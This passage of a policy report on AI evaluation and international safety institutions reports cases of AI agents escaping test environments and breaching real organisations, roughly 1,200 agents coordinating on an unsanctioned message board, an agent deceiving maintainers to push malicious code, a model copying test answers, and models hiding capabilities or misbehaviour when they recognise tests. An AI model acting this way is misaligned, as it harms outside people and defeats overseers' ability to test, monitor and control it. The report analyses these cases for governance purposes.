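That calculation assumes awareness caused the whole difference, which the robot study doesn't establish. In one episode the model noted that it was in a simulated test and reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer, but carried out the dangerous instruction anyway. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found only a weak link in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it examined the behaviour in depth in just one model. Evaluators also can't simply train a model to stop mentioning tests. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that the overall rate of such mentions is a poor target because different thoughts about a test affect behaviour differently.

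An evaluator who finds no sign that a model was aware of being tested hasn't shown that it was unaware. In the robot study, the GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely for the researchers to say much about them. A standard could require developers to give evaluators the full reasoning, as OpenAI did for METR. It could also require some tests that closely resemble ordinary use, and treat a large gap between the results of those tests and more obvious ones as a reason to investigate.

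Officials can draw wrong conclusions from sound measurements. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) quote a 2024 statement by Britain's institute that evaluations could not act as a "certification" of safety. They also describe Righetti's argument that a model unable to do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but a model that can do it isn't necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to guide an amateur through making a weapon.

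Righetti's first inference has become less secure, because a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do, and evaluators may not have brought out its best performance. He proposes starting with the evidence that would persuade policymakers to act, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs do better with the model's help, and designing practical tests from there. Scholefield and colleagues review other proposals that would instead make developers prove that their models are safe. Present tests fit Righetti's approach better, because a bad result can justify delaying a release but no result can justify certifying a model as safe.

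### Whether the tested model is the released one

A result applies only to the version that evaluators tested. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and one that METR calls "railfree". Britain's institute often switches off the developers' filters that block help with hacking, to learn what a model could do if somebody got past them. Evaluators learn little from such a test about how well the filters work, so a standard would need results for both versions, each clearly labelled.

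To prevent a swap, the laboratory could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The permanent identifier proposed earlier could then refer to a specific file. But developers often compress a model to run it more cheaply, which changes the fingerprint even though it may barely affect behaviour. The fingerprint also wouldn't detect changes made outside the weights, such as removing a filter, rewriting the standing instructions or connecting the model to new tools. A standard would have to list which of these changes require a new test.

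When a model runs on the developer's own servers, customers never see the weights. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would sign a certificate for each output, confirming which model produced it and from what input. A limited version of this already exists as open-source software, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips are secure enough to rely on, because researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. A laboratory could also send some of its old test questions to the public service and look for large differences in the answers. That would expose a careless substitution of one model for another, but probably not a small change to the same model.

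### When tests reach real systems

Several developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during evaluations. The largest case was OpenAI's. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found about 1,200 agents communicating through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

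Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had breached real companies after a testing partner's environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. Meta confirmed a similar breach in August. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) describes these cases and adds one from China, in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around the limits of its test environment and copied the answers from a public website, invalidating its score.

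Government testers had an incident too. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and deceived people there, but a human reviewer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

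Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run out of 35. These numbers are too small to rank the two models, and they come from unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and the agents did not break out of their test environment. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. A mistake in the instructions made some tasks look impossible to complete within the exercise, but agents also misbehaved in some runs that were set up correctly. AISI couldn't say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

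Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators had suspected the earlier disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI were publicity stunts. AISI's report is harder to dismiss that way because AISI has no product to advertise. The report is also a warning for anyone designing an international laboratory. AISI is one of the best-resourced institutes in the Network, yet nobody was watching the exercise live, so it noticed the problem through general security monitoring. It has since promised real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

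Cutting every test off from the internet would have prevented much of this, but AISI had allowed access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. Without those tools, a model could look less dangerous than it is. Laboratories can copy useful tools and websites into a closed network, though the copy takes work to maintain and may help the model recognise that it is being tested.

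### The scientists' letter

These failures prompted the scientists' open letter of October 2026. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first signatories, and the list had grown to 499 names by 19 October. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes its three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of hacking should adopt highly reliable containment at once, and should start by keeping those models off the internet.
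- Governments and experts should establish an international body to standardise safe ways of giving such models more access. The body would also record and track containment failures.
- Organisations should have to report security incidents involving such failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. CNA reports that he thinks the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. The signatories accept much of this. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter as calling some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Toby Walsh, a signatory, said that basic measures such as disconnecting the test environment could have prevented some of the incidents, according to the news site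 Arab48 (2026).

LeCun's reply is a good answer to anyone who treats the incidents as proof that AI will destroy humanity, but it is a much weaker objection to the proposed body, because technical standards and incident records are best at reducing engineering failures. Walsh compared the body to air accident investigation, which lets the whole industry learn from one crash, and added that countries could report incidents together without adopting the same regulations. The engineering explanation is also incomplete, because an open connection explains how AISI's agents reached strangers but not why the agents deceived them.

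Other critics doubt that a new body is needed. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said a few days before the letter that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. That may be true inside the Union, but the Act can't make a laboratory elsewhere report a failure that doesn't affect the European market.

The registry would need a definition of an incident. If the definition covered only actual damage, AISI's case might not qualify, although other testers could learn a great deal from it. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) suggests counting any event that weakens a claim in the developer's safety case, the documented argument that its system doesn't threaten national security. This definition would include near misses. It would also link the registry to testing, since a breach during an evaluation could show that an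 earlier favourable result was wrong. Developers would have to notify their government of an incident within 24 hours.

The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts that robust containment is years away and that models' abilities will advance much faster than computer security. If so, keeping the most capable models off the internet during tests is a sensible default, even though it makes the tests less realistic, and evaluators should have to justify each exception.

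### Testing without giving away secrets

Evaluators learn more when developers give them more access. METR received GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and heard about incidents inside OpenAI, some of which involved attempts to hide misbehaviour. METR warned that if later models show fewer such problems, they may only have learned to evade detection. Outsiders could rule that out only with deep access to the company's internal systems, which conventional pre-release tests don't provide.

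Companies have good reasons to refuse such access. A competitor that obtained a stolen copy of the weights would have the whole product, and the same access could expose training methods. Governments also have secrets to protect. The location and capacity of a data centre may matter to the military, and a realistic test of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons could reveal what the people who wrote the test know. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the transparency-security trade-off.

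Confidential computing is the compromise closest to use. The developer supplies an encrypted model, the evaluator supplies encrypted questions, and both inspect the program that will run the model on the questions. The program runs in a protected area of the chip, and both sides learn only the result. AISI has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software. The Board warns that confidential computing is unlikely to withstand every state's attacks. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology and related security features.

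Two rival states could instead build a neutral data centre. The evaluators would supply and guard the computers, while the developer's side would control the surrounding rooms and limit what information could leave. Even a generous limit would protect the weights, because a thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most 1,000 bits, while a model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. For checks on computation alone, the Board suggests sealed power meters and monitors on the connections between chips, which measure how heavily the chips are used without revealing what they compute.

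The less information leaves the secure site, the harder it is to find mistakes. The teams in the Network's first joint test needed each other's logs to explain why their scores differed, and METR detected the cheating only by looking at how the model had solved its tasks. A workable arrangement would release brief results by default and let a few cleared examiners from each side study the full logs inside the site when something looked wrong.

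The examiners would also need the right to publish their conclusions. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR said the review was meant to protect secrets and did not change its conclusions, but advised the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An international standard could let developers remove trade secrets from a report while guaranteeing that the examiners' conclusions are published.

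Even if a developer agrees to give access, its government may refuse. Until 11 October 2026 the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving AISI early access to their models for safety testing, CNA reports.

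## Designs for an international safety laboratory or inspectorate

A laboratory that tests models for many countries would need a right of access that doesn't depend on one government's goodwill. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act, comes closest to having such a right. Other designs are still proposals, ranging from a light audit of national regulators to a worldwide ban on large training runs.

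### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A law firm's bulletin, WSGR Data Advisor (2026), lists powers to demand documents, access a model for testing, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, wherever the company is headquartered. No member state can veto such a decision, so these powers are supranational.

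Under Article 101, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

The AI Office may evaluate a model on only two grounds, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*, an online text of the provision with a short summary. It may do so if the provider's documents don't settle whether the provider has complied with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases it must first consult a board of member-state representatives. The Commission's request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the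 fines for refusing.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission can set a minimum speed for the model's responses, so that a provider can't obstruct a test by slowing the service down. It can also make the provider switch off logging of what the testers do, which would help keep test questions secret and out of the next model's training data.

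The Commission can hire outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Few organisations can test frontier models, and some of the best ones regularly work with developers, so a strict reading of this rule could leave the Commission with too few candidates.

The Commission must give a company at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings before fining it. If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and has initial evidence of a breach, it can act faster and keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. No national institute in the Network has a comparable power over models from abroad.

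### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their agents' break-ins, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites but had not independently verified.

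On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

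These steps are modest for an office with such large powers. As of mid-October, the Commission had not established a breach or imposed a sanction, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. In November, three research and advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. Virkkunen says that requests always come first and that investigations remain possible. That order is reasonable for the first four months, but it means the office has not yet publicly used its power to test models.

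That power may not cover models that haven't been released. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers therefore doubt that the Act covers the Hugging Face attack, but a Commission official told Euronews that it can apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office would have to wait for a model's release before acting on a failure in a developer's laboratory. To act earlier, an international body would need a mandate that expressly covers models still in development.

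The AI Office is also short of people. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff, though it has no power to compel anyone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the policy group Pour Demain thought the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

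### What the United Nations has

The UN's two AI bodies have no testers and no power over companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess published research on AI's risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss policy. The panel could tell governments how reliable a type of test is, but it can't run that test on an unreleased model.

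The EU has its own scientific panel, separate from the UN's. The European Commission called a special meeting of that panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss models escaping control and the difficulty of monitoring them. Unlike the UN panel, the EU panel can issue an alert that can lead to an evaluation. The UN panel could gain similar influence if states required a laboratory to respond to its warnings.

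### Functions that a body can combine or separate

Ho and colleagues divided the work of international AI institutions into eight functions:

- supporting safety research
- building scientific consensus
- developing frontier AI
- distributing access to it
- setting safety standards
- helping states and companies apply them
- monitoring compliance, including through audits and licences
- controlling inputs such as chips

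The 2023 paper "International Institutions for Advanced AI" groups governance functions into four possible institutions. A commission would build consensus, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. A governance organisation would handle standards, their application and perhaps monitoring. A collaborative would develop frontier AI or give poorer countries access to it. A safety project would bring together researchers, computing power and models.

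The UN panel is close to the first of these institutions. The AI Office monitors compliance, but only with European law. Ho and colleagues thought that common standards would help harmonise regulation and make AI safer, but would do nothing about rivalry between states. They suggested addressing that through monitoring and control of the inputs to AI. This distinction is a good test of the proposals, since a body that only publishes standards can't reassure one government that another isn't secretly building something dangerous.

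### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify states rather than companies. Each member state would adopt minimum safety standards, license its own developers and check that they comply. The organisation would audit each state's regulatory system. Similarly, in aviation, an international body examines national regulators but doesn't inspect airlines itself.

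As a sanction, members would refuse to import products that contain AI from an uncertified state, and could also stop exporting AI chips to it. Scholefield and colleagues, who reviewed the main proposals, give the suggested threshold as 10²⁴ FLOP. The example model from the earlier sections, with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is more than a hundred times above that.

An international inspectorate should be cheap to run if national regulators pay for most of the testing. It would also need little access to models, which makes it easier to accept for governments that worry about espionage. A country that wants to join could copy another member's rules and ask for an audit.

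But a state can have good rules and apply them leniently to its most important company. Auditors who read only the regulator's files might miss this. They would need the right to pick a licensed model at random and repeat one of its tests, which would partly bring back the access problem. The trade penalty also works best against small countries. Refusing all American products that contain AI would be very costly for members, so American companies would probably keep most of their customers even if the United States lost its certificate. The design covers civilian AI but not military models.

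### An inspectorate like the IAEA

In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. For systems above a certain level of capability or computing power, an international authority would carry out inspections, require audits and restrict release.

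Such an authority could make decisions as the IAEA does. Nearly every state is a member of the IAEA, and richer states pay more. A board of 35 states decides most questions by simple majority and the budget by a two-thirds majority. If the board finds that a state has broken its inspection agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council. Under this design, the United States and China, which have the most leading AI developers, would be the hardest to punish because each has a veto on the Council.

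Nuclear inspectors have the advantage that they can weigh what they are looking for. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. At a plant that handles it, inspectors compare the books with the stock:

missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 20, ships 30 and has 82 left, then (100 + 20 − 30) − 82 = 8 kilograms are unaccounted for. Inspectors then have to find out whether this is a measurement error or whether enough material for a bomb is missing.

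The same equation works for AI chips. A data centre that starts with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000, scraps 500 and has 11,400 left is missing 100. But the equation can't detect the theft of model weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the developer's file in place and the result is (1 + 0 − 0) − 1 = 0. To prevent a large training run, an inspectorate could therefore borrow much of the IAEA's method, but it could borrow very little to stop a finished model from spreading.

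Inspectors would learn less from even a perfect count of chips than from an inventory of plutonium, because the same data centre can train a weather-forecasting model one month and a hacking model the next. They would also need to know what the chips compute, and the methods for checking this are still immature.

The IAEA also took a long time to gain its present powers. It opened in 1957, but the treaty that requires most of its members to accept inspection of all their nuclear material only entered into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons accepted that duty partly in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Ho and colleagues tentatively suggest that access to frontier AI could be a similar reward for joining an AI regime. But a model useful for medicine may also be useful for making weapons, so offering access could spread the danger.

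### Safety institutes with the power to order a pause

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would build on the existing safety institutes. Developers above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, information security and risk management. An international network of institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause in development if it found the risks unacceptable.

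The treaty would turn the Network into a regulator. It could take effect without a new headquarters, because the Network's members already know how to run tests together and national governments already fund the institutes. But governments would have to give the Network access to unreleased models and power over developers, both of which it now lacks.

The power to pause also suits current testing, which can justify stopping work but can't prove that a model is safe. The two other audits would cover failures that a capability test can't detect, such as poor protection of the weights, and might also reveal that nobody is watching the agents during an evaluation.

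The voting rule would make a large difference. Suppose ten institutes examine a dangerous model and each has a 90 per cent chance of recognising the danger. If a pause needs all ten votes, the chance of stopping the model is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If any one institute can order a pause, a dangerous model will almost never get through. But if each institute wrongly objects to a harmless model 5 per cent of the time, the chance of an unnecessary pause is

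1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40 per cent. Requiring six votes out of ten would stop the dangerous model more than 99 per cent of the time and almost never stop the harmless one.

Real institutes would see much of the same evidence, so they could all make the same mistake. Some might also vote to protect a domestic company. A simple majority still looks much better than unanimity, which would give a veto to the home government of the developer under examination.

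The treaty also needs a rule for revising its compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues note that proposals for international agreements mostly set lower thresholds than national laws do, starting at 10²¹ FLOP. Under Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Heim and Koessler think it might need revising every couple of months. A treaty conference could hardly work that fast, so states would have to let a technical committee change the threshold within agreed limits.

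### Canada's technology stability board

In late 2026, Canada's government is the most active in promoting a proposal for such a body. Prime Minister Mark Carney wants a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, discussed the board with his G7 counterparts in September. Solomon said the board would evaluate models before their release.

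Solomon's description goes well beyond the precedent. A group that makes recommendations can work from its members' reports, but one that tests unreleased models needs access to them, as well as computers and technical staff. Carney described a smaller task in November, after talking to China's President Xi Jinping. NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"* reports that he wanted "at a minimum" to develop ways of monitoring AI and to share lessons from incidents. This would be easier for China and the United States to join, but it would be a forum rather than a laboratory.

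In September, Carney also signed the leaders' call for an international institution (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The November letter to EU leaders called for them to back the Canadian board. On 3 December, Solomon said the need for the board had become more urgent, but he would not say whether anyone had agreed to set it up (Global News, 2026, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*). Canada has not announced who would belong to the board, pay for it or vote on its decisions.

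### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory. People who call for a "CERN for AI" agree that governments should pool money and scientists, but they have at least three different institutions in mind.

Some people want a shared facility for building competitive AI rather than a safety laboratory. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, compared a European programme of very large AI data centres to CERN. Such a programme would give researchers and companies more computing power.

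Others want a laboratory that studies how to make AI safe. Ho and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for their safety project, whose staff would work on evaluations and safeguards, perhaps with privileged access to companies' models. They doubt that companies would provide enough access, and worry that the project would draw safety researchers away from the developers who most need them. It would draw away fewer if it trained new researchers in countries without a frontier developer.

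The third group wants an international laboratory to be the only one allowed to build the most capable models. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposes a highly secure institution jointly supported by its member states. The members would forbid all other development of advanced AI and share the benefits among themselves. In Miotti and Wasil's version, this monopoly would begin at 10²⁴ FLOP.

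Under a similar plan by Bilge, also in the review by Scholefield and colleagues, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP. Nobody, including the laboratory, could train a model above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The example model is at more than four times that limit, so the plan would forbid it everywhere. The small distilled model from the registry examples, at 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, could be trained only in the joint laboratory.

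The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes limits based on levels of risk instead of fixed numbers. Companies could develop models up to a "tolerable" level of risk. Above that level, only an international joint laboratory could continue development. Above an "unacceptable" level, all development would stop until adequate safeguards existed. These limits track danger more closely than a compute threshold does, but somebody has to judge a model's risk before the model exists, and the companies closest to a limit would have a strong incentive to dispute that judgement.

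CERN had conditions that a joint AI laboratory would lack. Its founders wanted to study particles, and no company was already selling the results. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its findings. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income. The accelerators were too expensive for most members to build alone, so scientists had to use the shared ones.

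Private companies already own the large computing clusters used to train AI models and compete to sell those models, which governments also see as having military value. If an international laboratory published its model weights, they would be available to everyone, including people who want to misuse them, but keeping them secret would mean giving up the openness of CERN. A monopoly laboratory would also have to persuade or force existing developers to stop.

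The comparison works better for safety research. Many governments need the same tests, few can afford to develop them alone, and a better method for detecting deception keeps its value when others use it. Tests whose questions must stay secret are an exception. A safety laboratory could publish its methods and leave developing frontier models to others, but it would still depend on companies or governments for access to those models.

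### An agreement to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, wants to stop the development of superintelligence, which it considers likely to cause human extinction. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing AI systems that the coalition considered safe.

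Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. The number sounds absurdly small, but at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years, to reach the banned level. Somebody who could hide 160 chips would need six months. Satellite images only reliably reveal sites with around 10,000, so the coalition would depend heavily on records of who owns the chips.

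MIRI's agreement needs much less testing than the other designs, because a training run above the compute limit would be illegal however well the model behaved. This avoids the problem of models recognising when they are being tested. But compute limits become weaker as algorithms improve, so MIRI would also ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build or the agreement harder to check. Governments would have to decide which papers and experiments are illegal. The ban would severely restrict scientific freedom and be harder to enforce than the limits on chips, since a researcher may need only a laptop to work out a better algorithm.

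The sanctions would begin with measures such as trade restrictions and could escalate to sabotage or military attacks on data centres. MIRI argues that such threats are necessary because superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. Anyone who thinks extinction is much less likely will find it hard to accept the risk of war between nuclear powers. MIRI concedes that the political will for the agreement doesn't yet exist.

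### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic, which such bodies would regulate, both asked for international action in June 2026. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an organisation that would let the world act together, including by slowing the development of frontier models when necessary, to give safety research and society time to catch up. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that Anthropic had said the week before that slowing global AI development "would likely be a good thing", if it were possible.

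Both companies were worried about AI systems that help to build their successors. Anthropic pointed to evidence of this inside the company. OpenAI expected that AI systems might do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, and it was still working towards that goal when it asked for a body that could slow it down. These positions are compatible if competition forces companies to race, because a company can want everyone to slow down while believing that it would lose customers by slowing down alone.

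Gizmodo notes that both companies expected to list their shares in 2026, which could make it harder for them to put safety before profit. A slowdown that applied to everyone could also protect their lead over smaller rivals. These interests are a reason to keep companies out of the vote on when a slowdown begins or ends, but not a reason to reject the idea.

OpenAI's request goes further than the Canadian board or the certification of states, neither of which would have the power to slow a company down. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would fit the request better, because it would let the institutes pause development when test results warranted it and let developers continue once they had fixed the problem. MIRI's agreement would also slow development, but it would forbid the automated researcher that OpenAI is trying to build.

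### One body or several

Supporters of an international laboratory often want it to do research, write standards and inspect companies. One reason to separate these jobs is to avoid conflicts of interest. A joint laboratory that built the world's most capable model would have to judge whether its own model was safe. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split the two jobs after years of criticism that the commission put promotion first.

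The jobs also require different ways of working. Researchers want to publish, while inspectors have to keep companies' secrets. A scientific panel needs members from many countries to earn those countries' trust, but a government may refuse to give its rivals' scientists access to a model's weights. If one institution did everything, a political fight over an inspection could cut off funding for research that nobody objects to.

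However, good inspectors need to understand the science. The Network's institutes found faults in their tests by running models and comparing logs, and a standards committee that never ran a model would probably have missed them. People with the necessary skills are also scarce. The AI Office's evaluation unit has only 36 people, and the EU could hardly spread them over three institutions. The IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material, and the help it offers gives poorer states a reason to remain members.

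The objection is convincing for research on testing, which should be done in the same institution as the tests, but it doesn't justify giving the inspectorate a frontier model of its own to defend. States should also set the limits on acceptable risk, with advice from the laboratory, because these limits involve political choices that scientists have no mandate to make. A sensible first step would therefore be a laboratory that develops and runs tests but builds no frontier models, with a separate council of governments to decide how to respond to the results.

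### The designs compared

| Design | Members | What it examines or builds | Who decides | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (exists) | 27 EU states | Models on the EU market | European Commission | Market ban; fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Certification of states | States that adopt minimum standards | National regulators | An international organisation; members apply the penalties | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
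| Inspectorate like the IAEA | Potentially almost all states | Data centres and models above a threshold | A board of states, if it follows the IAEA | Report to the UN Security Council |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | States that sign the treaty | Models, security and risk management above a compute threshold | A network of safety institutes | Pause in development |
| Technology stability board | Not settled; Canada has raised it with the G7 | Models before release, or incidents only | Not settled | None announced |
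| CIGI's joint laboratory | Parties to a framework convention | Builds models above "tolerable" risk | Parties to the convention | Ban above "unacceptable" risk |
| MAGIC | States that sign up to a moratorium | Builds all advanced AI | Member states | Ban on advanced AI development elsewhere |
| MIRI's agreement | A coalition led by the United States and China | Chips, training runs and research | The coalition | Force, after trade restrictions and other measures |

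## What memoranda, declarations and treaties commit a state to

Most of the proposed laboratories and inspectorates would need governments to sign a document first, and a laboratory could rely on those governments only as far as the document bound them. Governments and companies signed several texts on AI in the autumn of 2026. None of the main ones obliges a government to act on a test result, so they give little support to the third of the five premises, that states will agree to use the results.

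### Four forms of commitment

The forms differ mainly in what the other side can do after a breach:

| Form | Who makes it | What others can do after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Two governments, or a government and a company | Complain, or stop cooperating |
| Political declaration | Usually several governments | Criticise |
| Company pledge | One or more companies | Criticise, or buy elsewhere; a regulator may act if the promise deceived customers |
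| Treaty | States | Demand that the state end the breach and repair the damage; suspend their own duties if the breach is serious; go to court if both sides accept its jurisdiction |

A document's title doesn't settle whether it is legally binding. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their 1963 hotline through a "memorandum of understanding" that entered into force as a binding agreement on the day they signed it. In 1994 the International Court of Justice decided that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Bahrain and Qatar were an international agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to make one.

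Courts look at the wording and circumstances of a document to decide whether it is legally binding, so officials who want to avoid legal duties choose their verbs carefully. In British practice, a treaty normally uses "shall" and a memorandum "will". A sentence about what governments "will" do can therefore sound more binding than it is.

A treaty binds states, and usually binds developers only through national law. In Britain, a treaty has no direct effect in the courts until Parliament legislates. Suppose a treaty required tests before the release of any model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and one party never passed the necessary law. The developer of the example model, at 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, could release it untested without breaking its own country's law, but its government would be breaching its obligations to the other parties.

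### Joining and leaving a treaty

A state chooses whether to join a treaty, but the phrase "voluntary treaty" is misleading because, once the state has joined, the duties bind it even if a later government dislikes them. It can usually leave, but only in the ways that the treaty or general treaty law allows.

Joining a treaty often takes two steps. By signing, a government shows that it intends to join, and it must not defeat the treaty's purpose unless it makes clear that it no longer intends to do so. The full duties start when the state has ratified the treaty and enough others have done the same. In the United States, ratification normally needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. The US government signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 1998 but never ratified it, so the protocol's limits never applied to American emissions. Canada ratified the protocol but gave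 notice of withdrawal in December 2011, which took effect a year later.

The length of notice required for withdrawal would matter a great deal in an AI treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. If an AI treaty copied that period, a government could give notice, spend three months assembling chips and data, and start a training run the treaty had forbidden on the day its duties ended. The example model's initial training took 90 days, so the government could have a finished base model about six months after giving notice. A year's notice would give the other parties longer to respond, and inspectors would keep their access rights throughout.

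### Framework conventions and their protocols

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out shared aims and a procedure for making more detailed agreements, called protocols. States can join the convention before they agree on limits. Singapore proposed a convention of this kind at the United Nations in September 2026.

The fullest design for an AI framework convention is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), the Canadian proposal that also includes a joint laboratory, described above. The convention would have three aims: sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about its future. Its protocols could cover access to AI, military uses, manipulation and the concentration of power, among other subjects. The first would address public safety, because the risks are severe and nobody knows how soon they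 might arise.

The safety protocol would sort AI into four levels of risk. States would not need to coordinate on the lowest level, and they would license systems at the second level under common safety standards. The joint laboratory and the outright ban would apply to the two highest levels. A standard written for the second level would therefore be legally binding in every country that joined the protocol, which no standard for frontier models is today.

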